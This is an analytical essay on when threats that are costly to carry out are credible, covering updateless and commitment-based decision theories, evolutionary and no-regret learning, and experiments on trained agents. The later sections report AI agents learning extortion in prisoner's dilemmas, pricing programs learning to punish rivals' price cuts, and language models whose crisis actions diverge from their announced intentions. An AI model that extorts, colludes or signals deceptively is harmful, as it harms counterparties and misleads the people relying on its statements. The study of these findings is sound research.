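An updateless agent judges policies from an earlier state of belief, and its choice can depend on how early that state is. Suppose that half of all targets have a lawyer send a letter saying that they won't pay. Of the targets who send a letter, 10 per cent eventually comply, compared with 90 per cent of the others. Before any letter arrives, a policy of punishing every refusal is worth 5 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Exempting targets who send letters would be worth nothing, because every target who foresaw the exemption would send one. A threatener that judges policies from its beliefs before any letter arrives therefore punishes every refusal. If it starts from its beliefs after a letter has arrived, it takes the letter as given, values punishment at 5 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.5, and relents.

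Two threateners can also start at the same moment with different priors. If one puts *q* at 0.15 and the other at 0.25, only the second will punish, although both know that the target has refused and that punishing will cost them 1. A causal reasoner's choice after the refusal wouldn't depend on its prior for *q*.

One reply is to set the starting point at the moment when the threatener adopts updateless reasoning. That gives a definite answer, but what happens to the target then depends on whether the threatener adopted the theory before or after the letter. An earlier starting point avoids this problem but excludes more of what the threatener knows, until it has no good grounds for any estimate of *q*. The formula can be applied to any prior, so it does not determine which starting point to use.

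### Does the target's forecast depend on the policy?

The calculation assumed that targets would refuse if the policy was to relent. If they instead comply with probability *q*′, because they can't reliably tell which policy the threatener has, the break-even rate rises, as it did for a threatener that could bind itself. With *q* at 0.5, punishing is the better policy only if *q*′ is below 0.375. If targets can't tell the policies apart at all, *q*′ is also 0.5, and relenting is worth 2 while punishing is worth 1.5. An updateless threatener would then relent after a refusal, just as a causal reasoner would.

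Dai built this condition into the original proposal. The algorithm pays in counterfactual mugging only if paying sufficiently raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. When the payment is $100 and the prize is $10,000, an increase of one percentage point is enough. The threatener with *q* at 0.5 needs its policy to raise compliance by 12.5 percentage points, so it needs much more perceptive targets.

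A target that reads the threatener's code could clearly make a forecast that depends on the policy. A human target has to go by a face, a record or a reputation, which may correlate with a policy of punishing without depending on it in the required sense. Levinstein and Soares (2020) try to define this sense in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They present *functional decision theory*, the related theory that Schwarz criticises, in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. Their notion of *subjunctive dependence* covers cases where two systems implement the same mathematical function and therefore must give the same result, even if neither affects the other.

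A technical problem remains because a program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if it were different means reasoning from an impossibility. In Dai's formula, *M* handles this reasoning. Dai calls it a "mathematical intuition", and McAllister notes that Dai doesn't go into how it works. According to LessWrong's entry, researchers have not yet properly formalised the kind of uncertainty involved. For ordinary threats, one could still estimate *q* and *q*′ by comparing how targets treat threateners who punish and threateners who relent. An evidential reasoner could use these estimates directly, but a causal reasoner would ask whether they reflect more than a correlation.

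An agent that isn't updateless may also have a reason to punish. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may wonder whether it is the simulation. According to LessWrong, causal reasoners who take this possibility seriously can reach the updateless answer in counterfactual mugging. In the running game, suppose that a simulated threatener's decision to punish would lead the real target to comply, and that the threatener cares about the real payoff. Punishing then gains 4 if the threatener is the simulation and loses 1 if it is real, so it is worthwhile if the probability of being simulated exceeds one in five. A threatener that is sure it is real has no such reason to punish.

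### When the target is updateless too

In the formula, *q* stands for how targets respond to the threatener's policy. A target that also chooses its policy in advance may refuse threats so that nobody finds it worthwhile to make them. The threatener's expectations should then depend on the target's policy, which depends on what the target expects of the threatener. Neither can assign its probabilities without some theory of how the other assigns its own.

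People noticed the gap early. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one participant asks whether two AIs would cooperate if they met in a single prisoner's dilemma and couldn't read each other's code, and admits to being confused. Ordinary game theory often leaves several equilibria too, and the theorem about commitment devices allowed everything from full extortion to none. But in the running game, subgame perfection selected a single outcome. Updateless decision theory removes that criterion, and its supporters have not agreed on a replacement.

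### Commitment theory

These theories have little academic support. One critic, in an essay on *Functional Decision Theory*, says that no academic decision theorists adopt that theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) suggests that the two camps have been answering different questions.

Schmied illustrates the dispute with a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two boxes. The left one visibly contains a live bomb, and the right one will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if it expected you to choose the right box on seeing the bomb. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion such predictions. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because people with that policy almost always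 find the box empty. Critics regard this recommendation as a refutation of the theory.

Schmied proposes that we stop calling such a choice rational. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be useful, so a person could make one "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would still cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". According to Schmied, this gives the same practical advice as functional decision theory without its strange claims about altering the past or acting for other versions of oneself.

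In the running game with *q* at 0.5, relenting would be the rational act after a refusal, even though the threatener should have made itself into an agent that punishes. Lewis and Kavka had already separated these two verdicts. Schmied adds that a single commitment can cover every threat, including those the agent never thought about. Schmied argues that theories on which agents adopt dispositions one at a time fail in situations nobody anticipated.

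Dai was among the first to reply to Schmied on LessWrong, and objected to giving up the word "rational". For Dai, the term is part of the question of what one should do. Until we have ruled out a more elegant account, on which people should always do what is rational, Dai thinks it makes no sense to concede that they should make themselves irrational. Schmied answered that the new framing was mainly a way to start conversations with sceptics. In the essay, Schmied says that this framing is not the view he or she prefers, and that a full defence of these choices can't avoid metaphysics.

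Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed functional decision theory with Nate Soares, told Schmied that the two theories are not equivalent. A causal reasoner that makes a grand commitment becomes what LessWrong writers call *Son-of-CDT*, which Yudkowsky says loses every race to commit first. The same problem arose when the target read the program on Monday, because a causal reasoner has no reason to honour forecasts made before it committed itself. Schmied thinks the difference hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough to distinguish the two theories. That is plausible, but it would not help a program whose code a target had already read.

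The philosopher Kenny Easwaran accepted the division of labour and argued that both theories are right, because causal decision theory identifies the rational act and functional decision theory identifies the rational algorithm. In Easwaran's view, Newcomb problems (puzzles about predicted choices, like those above) show that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. Schmied disagreed, saying that supporters of functional decision theory mean to defend the act itself and are right to do so. Another commenter thought the reframing left only something trivial, since classical decision theory already recommends the same choices to anyone who must first commit to an algorithm and then follow it.

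Other replies asked whether a person could make the great commitment, or would want to. Schmied compared it to telling oneself in the evening to get up early, which sometimes works. Kavka's toxin puzzle suggests that it would work less well for someone who still believed, when the time came, that acting on the commitment was irrational. One reader worried about locking in bad commitments by mistake. Schmied answered that the commitment is deliberately vague, so anyone who finds that it demands something crazy can decide that they never meant that. This reassures the person who commits, but it weakens any threat that rests on the commitment, because the threatener can still relent by deciding, after a refusal, that the commitment never covered this case.

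Another reader would give up a few hundred dollars to honour what a past self would have wanted, but would not burn to death for it. If threateners also have a limit on how much they would sacrifice, targets who know that limit have reason to believe only threats that would require no greater sacrifice to carry out.

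## Does trial-and-error learning remove threats that are costly to carry out?

The theories so far concern agents that reason about what to do after a refusal. Many agents don't reason about it at all. Firms copy what has worked for other firms, animals repeat what has brought them food, and programmers train software by rewarding good results. Behaviour that does badly tends to die out under this kind of learning, and punishing always leaves the threatener worse off than relenting would. But the threatener suffers that loss only after a refusal, so learning has no loss to act on while the threat works.

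### Strategies that always do worse

The best-known model of trial and error is the *replicator dynamic*. It describes a large population in which each member uses one strategy. A strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff.

The model comes from biology, but it also describes some simple kinds of learning. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, derive it by assuming that people occasionally compare their payoff with a randomly varying aspiration and copy someone chosen at random if they fall short. Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012), in *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, derive it by assuming that a learner keeps a running score of what each action would have earned and chooses high-scoring actions exponentially more often.

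The replicator dynamic removes strictly dominated strategies. If strategy A always earns at least *d* more than strategy B, the ratio of B's users to A's users shrinks at a proportional rate of at least *d*, so B dies out as long as somebody used A at the start.

Other dynamics are less reliable at removing dominated strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that every dynamic meeting four mild conditions lets a strictly dominated strategy survive in some game. The dynamic must respond continuously to payoffs, and strategies with higher payoffs must tend to spread. The population must not stop changing while anyone could gain by switching, and agents must take up an unused strategy if it becomes the best one available. The replicator dynamic fails the last two conditions because pure imitators can't adopt a strategy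 that nobody uses.

In one example, Hofbauer and Sandholm use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which losing lowers a player's payoff more than winning raises it. Agents switch to strategies that are currently doing better than their own, and play cycles without settling. Hofbauer and Sandholm then add a "feeble twin" of scissors, which always earns slightly less than scissors. When paper is common, the twin still does better than paper, so some paper players switch to it. From most starting points, the share of the population using the twin exceeds one sixth again and again, however long play continues. This can happen only because play never settles. When these dynamics converge, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no one uses a strictly dominated strategy.

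### Why a costly threat escapes

A plan to punish refusal is only weakly dominated, because when the target complies, it earns as much as a plan to relent. To see why this matters, suppose that threateners and targets from two large populations meet at random and play the running game. Players can't commit beforehand and don't know their opponents' records.

Let *y* be the share of threateners who plan to punish and *r* the share of targets who refuse. Punishers earn 4(1 − *r*) − *r* on average and relenters earn 4(1 − *r*), so punishers are behind by *r*. Refusing brings a target −10*y* on average and complying brings −4, so refusers are ahead by 4 − 10*y*. When a population has two strategies, the replicator dynamic changes the share *x* of one of them at a rate of *x*(1 − *x*) times its advantage over the other. Writing *y*′ and *r*′ for the rates of change,

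*y*′ = −*y*(1 − *y*)*r*

*r*′ = *r*(1 − *r*)(4 − 10*y*).

The share of threateners who punish never rises, because *y*′ is never positive. But the pressure against punishing is proportional to *r*, and refusals also decline as long as more than 40 per cent of threateners are punishers. If refusals die out before the share of punishers falls to 40 per cent, the remaining punishers stay, because they never have to carry out the threat.

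Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows which starting points lead to this result. The quantity

4 ln *y* + 6 ln(1 − *y*) − ln(1 − *r*)

stays constant as the populations change. Suppose that half of the targets refuse at first and 60 per cent of threateners are punishers. The quantity is then about −6.85. Once refusals have disappeared, the last term is zero, and the other two add up to −6.85 when *y* is about 0.48. The process therefore ends with no refusals and with about 48 per cent of threateners still planning to punish.

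If only 50 per cent are punishers at the start, the quantity is about −6.24. It can't be higher than −6.73 without refusals, so refusals can't disappear. Refusals fall from 50 to about 39 per cent while the punishers decline to 40 per cent, and then refusals rise again. In the end every target refuses and the punishers are extinct.

| Targets refusing at the start | Share of punishers needed at the start for the threat to survive |
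|---|---|
| 10% | about 47% |
| 50% | about 59% |
| 90% | about 73% |

The threat is also more likely to survive if targets learn faster than threateners. If they learn twice as fast, the 59 per cent in the middle row falls to about 53, because more targets give in before the threateners learn to relent.

The odds that a threatener is a punisher, *y*/(1 − *y*), fall at a proportional rate of *r*. If punishing were strictly dominated, this rate would stay above some positive number, and the odds would go to zero. Here the rate itself goes to zero, quickly enough that the odds start at 1.5 and level off at about 0.91.

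Even a small loss that doesn't depend on what the target does would change this. If being ready to punish lowered the threatener's payoff by 0.1 per encounter, the plan would be strictly dominated, punishers would keep declining after refusals had stopped, and targets would eventually start refusing again. Occasional mistakes by targets have a similar effect. If 1 per cent of targets always refused by accident, the share of punishers would fall from 48 to 40 per cent after about 31 units of time, where a unit is the time in which an advantage of 1 multiplies a strategy's odds by about 2.7. If only one target in a thousand did so, the same fall would take about 310 units. Trial and error does respond to the small loss that made punishing the worse choice in the argument from mistakes, but it responds slowly, and other influences on threateners may be stronger.

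A longer memory also helps remove the threat. Laraki and Mertikopoulos study learners who add up their running scores a second time, which gives older experience more weight. Payoffs then determine the acceleration of change instead of its speed. Weakly dominated strategies die out under this rule if the learners start with no bias towards either option. In the running example, early refusals would start threateners shifting away from punishment, and the shift would continue after the refusals stopped.

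### The ultimatum game

The best-studied case of this kind is the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who plans to refuse low offers is making a threat that is costly to carry out, since refusing means giving up the money offered. Backward induction therefore predicts that responders will accept any positive amount and that proposers will offer as little as possible.

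When Güth and colleagues ran the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982, the most common offer was half, not the minimal offer that subgame perfection predicts. Later experiments confirmed that responders often refuse low offers. Some critics concluded that people simply follow norms of fairness. Gale and colleagues asked whether learning could produce generous offers without any preference for fairness.

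In a model by Gale and colleagues, proposers and responders divide a pie of 40. A proposer offers a whole number from 1 to 40, and a responder has a lowest acceptable offer in the same range. If players don't randomise, the game has 40 Nash equilibria, one for each offer that responders might insist on, but only the equilibrium with an offer of 1 is subgame perfect. Both populations followed the replicator dynamic, starting with every strategy equally common. Almost all proposers ended up offering 9, a little over 20 per cent of the pie. Many responders would have accepted less, but enough insisted on 9 to make lower offers less profitable.

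This might arise only because strategies can become so rare that nobody makes low offers and tests whether responders would reject them. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise. In each population, a fixed fraction of those revising their strategy confuse the game with another one and choose at random.

| Noise | Most common final offer |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Responders ten times as noisy as proposers | 9 |
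| Equal, at any level from 0.01 to 10 per cent | 7 |
| Responders a tenth as noisy as proposers | 2 or 3 |
| Responders a hundredth as noisy as proposers | 1 |

The outcome depends on which population is noisier, and hardly at all on the total amount of noise. Confused proposers make low offers, and responders who refuse them earn less than those who accept. Some confused responders insist on high offers, and they replace the ones that learning removes. A tiny amount of noise can therefore sustain a threat if it mostly affects responders.

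Gale and colleagues give a reason to expect more noise from responders than from proposers. People pay less attention when they have little at stake, and responders lose almost nothing by refusing when most offers are close to zero. When each population's noise in the model depended on the gap between its best and worst payoffs, responders ended up two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers. The final offer was 9 for all 16 combinations of settings tested.

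Where offers settle also depends on where the players start. In one of these versions, offers settled at 5 if all responders at first insisted on 5, and almost always at 10 if both sides started at 10 or more. Gale and colleagues suggest that people in the laboratory start well above the minimum because they bring norms from everyday bargaining, where power is more evenly divided.

### A chain-store game with one rival

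To explain these results, Gale and colleagues analyse a smaller version of the game with only two offers. A high offer gives each player 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and gives both nothing if the responder refuses. This game has the same structure as Selten's chain-store game with a single rival. The responder is the chain, refusing is like starting a price war, and making a high offer is like the rival staying out.

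Proposers do best to offer the high amount if more than a third of responders would refuse the low one. Without noise, the population can settle at any such share of refusers, as it can at any share of punishers above 40 per cent in the running game. Noise shifts the share within this range. If confused responders refuse half the time, they pull the share towards a half, while confused proposers lower it by making low offers, since refusing these earns less than accepting them. The threat survives small amounts of noise if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, and between 41 and 50 per cent of responders then plan to refuse low offers.

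The same calculation for the running game gives a ratio of about 5. If threateners are ten times as noisy as targets, the population can settle with about 49 per cent of threateners planning to punish and almost no targets refusing. If both are equally noisy, small amounts of noise eventually remove the threat.

Gale and colleagues offer this as a possible solution to the chain-store paradox that needs neither later rivals nor doubts about the chain's payoffs. It has limits, some of which they point out. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, refusal by half the responders would no longer deter low offers, and the threat would disappear whatever the noise levels. In the running game, the same would happen if punishment reduced the target's payoff by less than 8. The solution also requires that small differences in payoff have small effects. If all responders switched to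 the better strategy as soon as it was slightly better, the threat could not last.

Offers above the minimum survive more easily in the full game than in the small one, since offers of 7 survive equal noise. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* shows that the full game contains a separate small game for each offer above the minimum that responders might insist on. Equilibria with lower offers are easier to sustain because proposers lose more by undercutting those offers and noise leaves a larger share of the relevant responders ready to refuse.

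### Where does the noise come from?

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that the noise in this model favours high demands. A confused player is equally likely to choose any number from 1 to 40, so the average random choice is about 20, far above the level the population would reach through learning alone. In their version, a random change moves a strategy only a few steps from its previous value. Reaching the same average offers then took much higher rates of random change, in one illustration 75 per cent compared with 15 per cent in the original model. They also found that the model has several stable outcomes when random changes are rare, which Gale and colleagues seem to have overlooked.

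Gale and colleagues had acknowledged part of this, reporting that noise concentrated near zero led to lower offers but that extra weight on an even split made almost no difference. In the running game, noise of this kind could not sustain the threat if confused threateners planned to punish less than 40 per cent of the time.

The criticism applies to the effect of noise, not to the basic mechanism. In the worked example, 48 per cent of punishers survived without noise because targets gave in before threateners had learned to relent. Akdeniz and van Veelen write that without random changes almost every starting population ends at the lowest offer, but Gale and colleagues computed a final offer of 9, which conflicts with this claim.

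Akdeniz and van Veelen also object that models where refusing never benefits the responder don't fit the evidence. In such a model, the most common minimum acceptable offer should be close to zero, with higher minimums increasingly rare, but this pattern doesn't appear in laboratory experiments. They conclude that refusing must bring some advantage, for instance because proposers can find out who accepts low offers and offer those people less.

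Gale and colleagues did not claim to reproduce the data exactly. Refusals almost disappear in their model once it settles, whereas in experiments they often continue into the later rounds. The researchers attribute these later refusals to unfinished learning, and the initial ones to habits that make sense in everyday life, where a refusal can build a reputation or leave a buyer free to shop elsewhere. They compare these habits to tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again. This explanation is plausible, but it means the laboratory evidence only weakly supports the model's account of how threats survive in the long run.

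### What do players have to observe?

The learners so far only shift gradually towards actions with higher payoffs. More sophisticated learners hold beliefs about their opponents, update them, and sometimes accept a loss to find something out. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) studies learners of this kind. Each plays the game many times against strangers, starts with beliefs that rule nothing out, and by default sees only how each of its own matches ended. The paper examines what happens when players live a long time and care a lot about the future.

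Clark and colleagues ask whether learning supports *iterated weak dominance*, which deletes weakly dominated strategies, then any that are weakly dominated in the smaller game, and so on. In the running game, this procedure first deletes the plan to punish. Complying is then strictly worse than refusing, so only (relent, refuse) is left. They find that learning does not justify this procedure in general, for two reasons.

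One reason is that a dominated strategy can be a low-risk experiment. In one of their games, the first player can stay out and get 0 or enter in one of two ways, after which the second player goes left or right without seeing which way the first player entered. With safe entry, the first player loses 1 whatever the second player does. With risky entry, it gains 2 if the second player goes left and loses 5 if the second player goes right. Staying out strictly dominates safe entry. But a newcomer who suspects that second players go right will use safe entry to find out, because it gives the same information as risky entry at lower risk. Second players then mostly face safe entry, and their best reply to it is to go right. They therefore continue to go right, and experienced first players stay out.

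The other reason is lack of data. In a three-player game, the second player may never use a certain dominated strategy, but the third may see the second enter too rarely to learn this. The third player can then keep preparing for that strategy.

Learning does lead to backward induction if players see each other's whole strategies after every match, including what an opponent would have done in situations that didn't arise. Clark and colleagues prove this for simple games in which nobody moves twice, each player knows all earlier moves, and no player is indifferent between two endings. The running game meets these conditions. Threateners never rule out a refusal, so they always prefer the plan to relent. Targets see that plan even in matches where they complied, learn that nobody punishes, and start refusing.

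Targets that see only the outcomes of their own matches must refuse a threat to find out whether it would be carried out. A target that thinks punishment is 50 per cent likely loses 1 on average by refusing once instead of complying, but if it learns that threateners relent, it saves 4 in every later encounter. A patient target will therefore experiment, while an impatient one may keep complying. Threats can then survive because targets overestimate the risk of punishment, even though every threatener would relent. In the replicator model, by contrast, some threateners would punish.

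Patience isn't always enough in longer games. In another example from Clark and colleagues, three players move in turn, and backward induction implies that each should pass. The second player moves so rarely that finding out how the third would respond is not worthwhile. The second player therefore plans to stop the game, so the first player stops it at once. This outcome disappears if all the players can see one another's whole strategies.

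Learning doesn't support every step of iterated weak dominance. Players learn that opponents rarely use a deleted strategy, but they may still think it more likely than another rarely used strategy. Observing more can also hinder learning. If people can learn how others behave without entering a game, they have less reason to enter, so others may never learn how they would have played.

### Algorithms without regret

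Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action in every period. An algorithm has *no regret* if its average regret per period goes to zero. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that in some games, specially chosen no-regret algorithms make every player use a strictly dominated strategy in every period, even though their average regret goes to zero at the best possible rate.

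A small example shows how this can happen. Two players each go left or right, and each does so carefully or carelessly. Both get 10 if they go the same way and 0 if they don't, and a player who is careful gets 1 more in either case. Being careless is therefore strictly dominated. If both players are always careless but alternate between left and right in step, each earns 10 every time. A player who had instead gone left carefully every time would have earned 11 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 6. Repeating any single action would have earned less than 10 on average, so neither player has any regret, although both could have earned 11 every time by alternating carefully.

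Piliouras and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in *congestion games*, where players choose among resources, such as roads, that become slower or more expensive as more people use them. This matters because theorists often use no-regret learning to argue that outcomes in these games will be reasonably efficient.

A stricter standard, based on *swap regret*, rules this out. Swap regret compares what an algorithm earned with what it would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. In the example, replacing every careless left with a careful left and every careless right with a careful right would gain 1 per period. If an algorithm's average swap regret goes to zero, the weight it gives strictly dominated strategies also goes to zero.

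The theorem mainly shows the limits of what the no-regret guarantee proves, and standard training methods need not behave like the algorithms it uses. Piliouras and colleagues describe those algorithms as "adversarially selected", and their construction makes the players reproduce a pattern chosen in advance. *Multiplicative weights*, one of the most common standard methods, repeatedly increases the probability of actions that would have done well. When it adjusts in very small steps, it becomes the replicator dynamic, which removes strictly dominated strategies.

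Costly threats can survive without such special algorithms. If every target complies, a threatener that plans to punish has no regret and no swap regret, because planning to relent would have earned the same. Multiplicative weights would leave the probability of punishing unchanged. A program that learns only from the results of its own actions has even less information, because without refusals it never chooses between punishing and relenting and gets no reward for either. Whether training removes the threat would then depend on how often targets refuse while they explore, and on whether what the program learns in other situations changes what it would do after a refusal.

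## Do trained AI agents adopt policies that include threats?

Experiments on trained agents can show that an agent issues threats, that it carries them out when the target refuses, or that its training rewarded the policy as a whole. Few experiments show all three. A threatening message shows only that the agent issues threats, since it might back down after a refusal. To find out whether it carries them out, the experimenter has to arrange a refusal. An agent that does carry them out may have learned to do so from human writing, rather than from rewards that reflected both the gains and the losses from threatening.

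### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The simplest examples come from a long series of prisoner's dilemmas between two players who exchange no messages. In each round, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, while defecting changes neither. Both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered *zero-determinant* strategies, which let one player fix a relationship between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate, meaning that they guarantee their user the larger share of any gains.

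One such strategy cooperates with probability 4/5 if the partner cooperated in the previous round, and defects if the partner defected. If the partner cooperates in a share *y* of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.8*y*. The extortioner then earns 2*y* − 0.8*y* = 1.2*y* per round, and the partner earns 1.6*y* − *y* = 0.6*y*, so the extortioner earns twice as much however the partner plays. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.6 per round and the extortioner 1.2.

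*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) describes a general condition under which such strategies work. In this example, the condition concerns a running total of the extortioner's payoff minus twice the partner's. The total rises by 4 each time the partner cooperates and falls by 5 each time the extortioner does. If the extortioner answers every cooperative move with a 4/5 chance of cooperating, its reply lowers the total by 4 on average, so the rises and falls cancel out in the long run. If the game might end after any round, the extortioner has to adjust for replies it never gets to make. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, it defects in the first round and raises the 4/5 to 8/9.

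This strategy resembles a threat policy, but by Schelling's criterion, defecting after a defection is only a warning, because it saves the extortioner 1 in that round. The extortioner does make a sacrifice when it insists on unequal terms that the partner won't accept. If the partner plays *tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's last move, cooperation dies out because the extortioner answers it with defection a fifth of the time, and both end up with almost nothing. The extortioner could have earned 1 per round by cooperating every time. Two extortioners playing each other bring their payoffs down to zero in the same way.

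McAvoy and colleagues extend zero-determinant strategies to *stochastic games*, in which the payoffs depend on a state that can change between rounds. In one example, a blue player and a red player can pick up a coin that alternates between blue and red. Taking any coin benefits the player who takes it, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also harms the other player. A player cooperates by taking only coins of their own colour. They propose an algorithm that lets a player learn, from experience alone, a strategy that at least approximately enforces a chosen relationship between the players' payoffs.

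They mainly use it to enforce equal payoffs, as a stand-in for fairness. Tit-for-tat enforces equal payoffs in the ordinary repeated game, and in one of their illustrations a partner that is learning to raise its own payoff soon cooperates with it. Against most other fixed strategies, such a partner would learn to defect. These results show that an agent can learn to control a partner's incentives, but not that an agent trained only to raise its own payoff would use that control for extortion, because the algorithm's goal here is the relationship between the payoffs.

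### Training on how the other side learns

An agent trained for its own payoff can miss the value of a threat if it ignores how others learn. Suppose a target in the running game learns to comply for good after five punished refusals. A threatener that meets this target 100 times and punishes every refusal loses 5 units and then gains 380. But if the threatener adjusts after every encounter and treats the target as a fixed part of its surroundings, it registers only that punishing brought −1 when relenting would have brought 0. It may therefore stop punishing before the target has learned to comply.

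*Opponent shaping* trains an agent to account for how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Early methods did this by calculating the other agent's next learning update, which depends partly on how the first agent plays. The first agent chooses its play for the payoff it will get against the other agent after that update. This requires knowing the other agent's learning rule, and the calculation becomes inconsistent if both agents are shaping, because each assumes that the other is a simpler learner than it is.

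*Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, which Chris Lu and colleagues published in 2022, removed the need to know the partner's learning rule. It treats many rounds of the partner's learning as one long game and rewards the shaping agent for its total payoff over all of them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned the kind of extortion Press and Dyson had described when its partners pursued their own payoffs. This is direct evidence that training can reward a whole policy of pressure. Lu and colleagues also found that two agents trained this way could learn to cooperate with each other.

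Later researchers applied shaping to larger games and to agents built on language models, and worked out why it can lead to cooperation. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), Meulemans and co-authors (2025) traced this cooperation to extortion. A shaping agent does best by extorting a simple learner, which only pursues its own payoff. When two agents that can extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A mixed population therefore matters because simple learners give agents a reason to learn extortion, and other shaping agents then push them towards more even cooperation.

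### When both sides try to extort

Earlier methods needed a strict division between simple agents that learned quickly and shaping agents that learned slowly. Weis and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could produce the same effect without that division. Their agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. Each agent is a small neural network that reads the whole history of the current game before every move.

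A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with a fixed rule. The rule consists of five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round, and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody tells the agent which kind it faces, so it has to work this out from the opponent's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. PPI, their own method, trains a network to predict how games unfold, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours the moves that lead to better simulated results. Agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues removed parts of the design.

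| What agents met in training | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Varied opponents, identity hidden | Cooperation |
| Varied opponents, identity revealed | Mutual defection |
| Only another learning agent | Mutual defection |

An agent that knows its opponent's identity, or only ever meets one kind of opponent, does not need to learn about its opponent during the game. If it cannot adapt to other agents during the game, they cannot shape its behavior.

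Weis and colleagues then trained agents in stages to examine the mechanism. They first trained an agent only against the fixed rules, and it learned to find a good reply to each within a single game. Next they froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, and the new agent learned to exploit this to get it to cooperate on unfair terms. With PPI, the new agent earned about 0.9 per round, more than the frozen agent but slightly less than the 1 that both would get from steady cooperation. With A2C, it earned about 1.25.

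Finally, they let two extortioners train against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more as a game went on, and training strengthened this tendency from one game to the next. Two copies of the worked strategy above would have ended in mutual defection because neither ever changes its terms, whereas these agents could.

This is the main evidence that mutual pressure can lead to cooperation, but the result is not fully reliable. When Weis and colleagues repeated the last stage with A2C, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later returned to mutual defection, which they attribute to unstable training. They also suggest that the mechanism could carry over to large language models, which adapt to their input and are trained on varied material, but they tested only small networks in a game with two actions.

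The result may also depend on the prisoner's dilemma, where both players gain by moving from extortion to cooperation. In the running game, compliance only moves 4 units from the target to the threatener. If both players could threaten each other in that game, their best joint outcome would be to stop making threats. The experiment also did not test whether agents learn to punish at a loss, because defecting never lowers a player's payoff in the current round.

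### Pricing programs that punish undercutting

Research on pricing algorithms comes closer to testing what happens after a refusal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program learned from its own profits and could see past prices, but could not communicate with the others. The programs learned to set prices above the competitive level.

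To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival responded by cutting its price, and prices then climbed back towards their earlier level over several periods. The programs had learned a policy of punishing price cuts, although no punishment was visible while prices stayed high. They could learn this policy because they tried random prices early in training and so were sometimes undercut.

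This test separates punishing a rival from charging a high price, but a price war only partly sacrifices profit. A firm loses customers if it doesn't respond to a rival's price cut, so some reduction would be profitable even if it had no effect on the rival's later behaviour. A costly threat in the strict sense would require a larger cut.

### Threats by language models in simulated crises

Language models can threaten one thing and then do another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recorded models' stated intentions and their actions in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. In every turn, both sides announced their intended action and then chose an action without seeing the other's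 choice for that turn. The options ranged from complete surrender, scored −95, to strategic nuclear war, scored 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

| Model | Action matched signal | Went further than signal | Stopped short of signal | Conditional threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 241 |
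| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 10 |

Payne counts a match when the action is within 50 points of the signal. This standard is loose at the lower end of the scale, where a border incursion, which scores 50, would match a signalled formal protest, which scores 3. The averages also don't show how Claude's play varied with the level of escalation. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels, but went beyond them 70 per cent of the time at middle levels, where nuclear weapons came into play.

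Payne also counted statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that", since a signal of what one will do next is not a threat unless it is conditional. There were 285, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases, or 27 per cent. This figure is not the compliance rate used in the break-even formula, because some of those opponents might have de-escalated anyway and because Payne's count treats some compliance as failure. For example, if the threat was to retaliate against a nuclear launch, an opponent that held its position and didn't launch had complied, but was counted as a failure.

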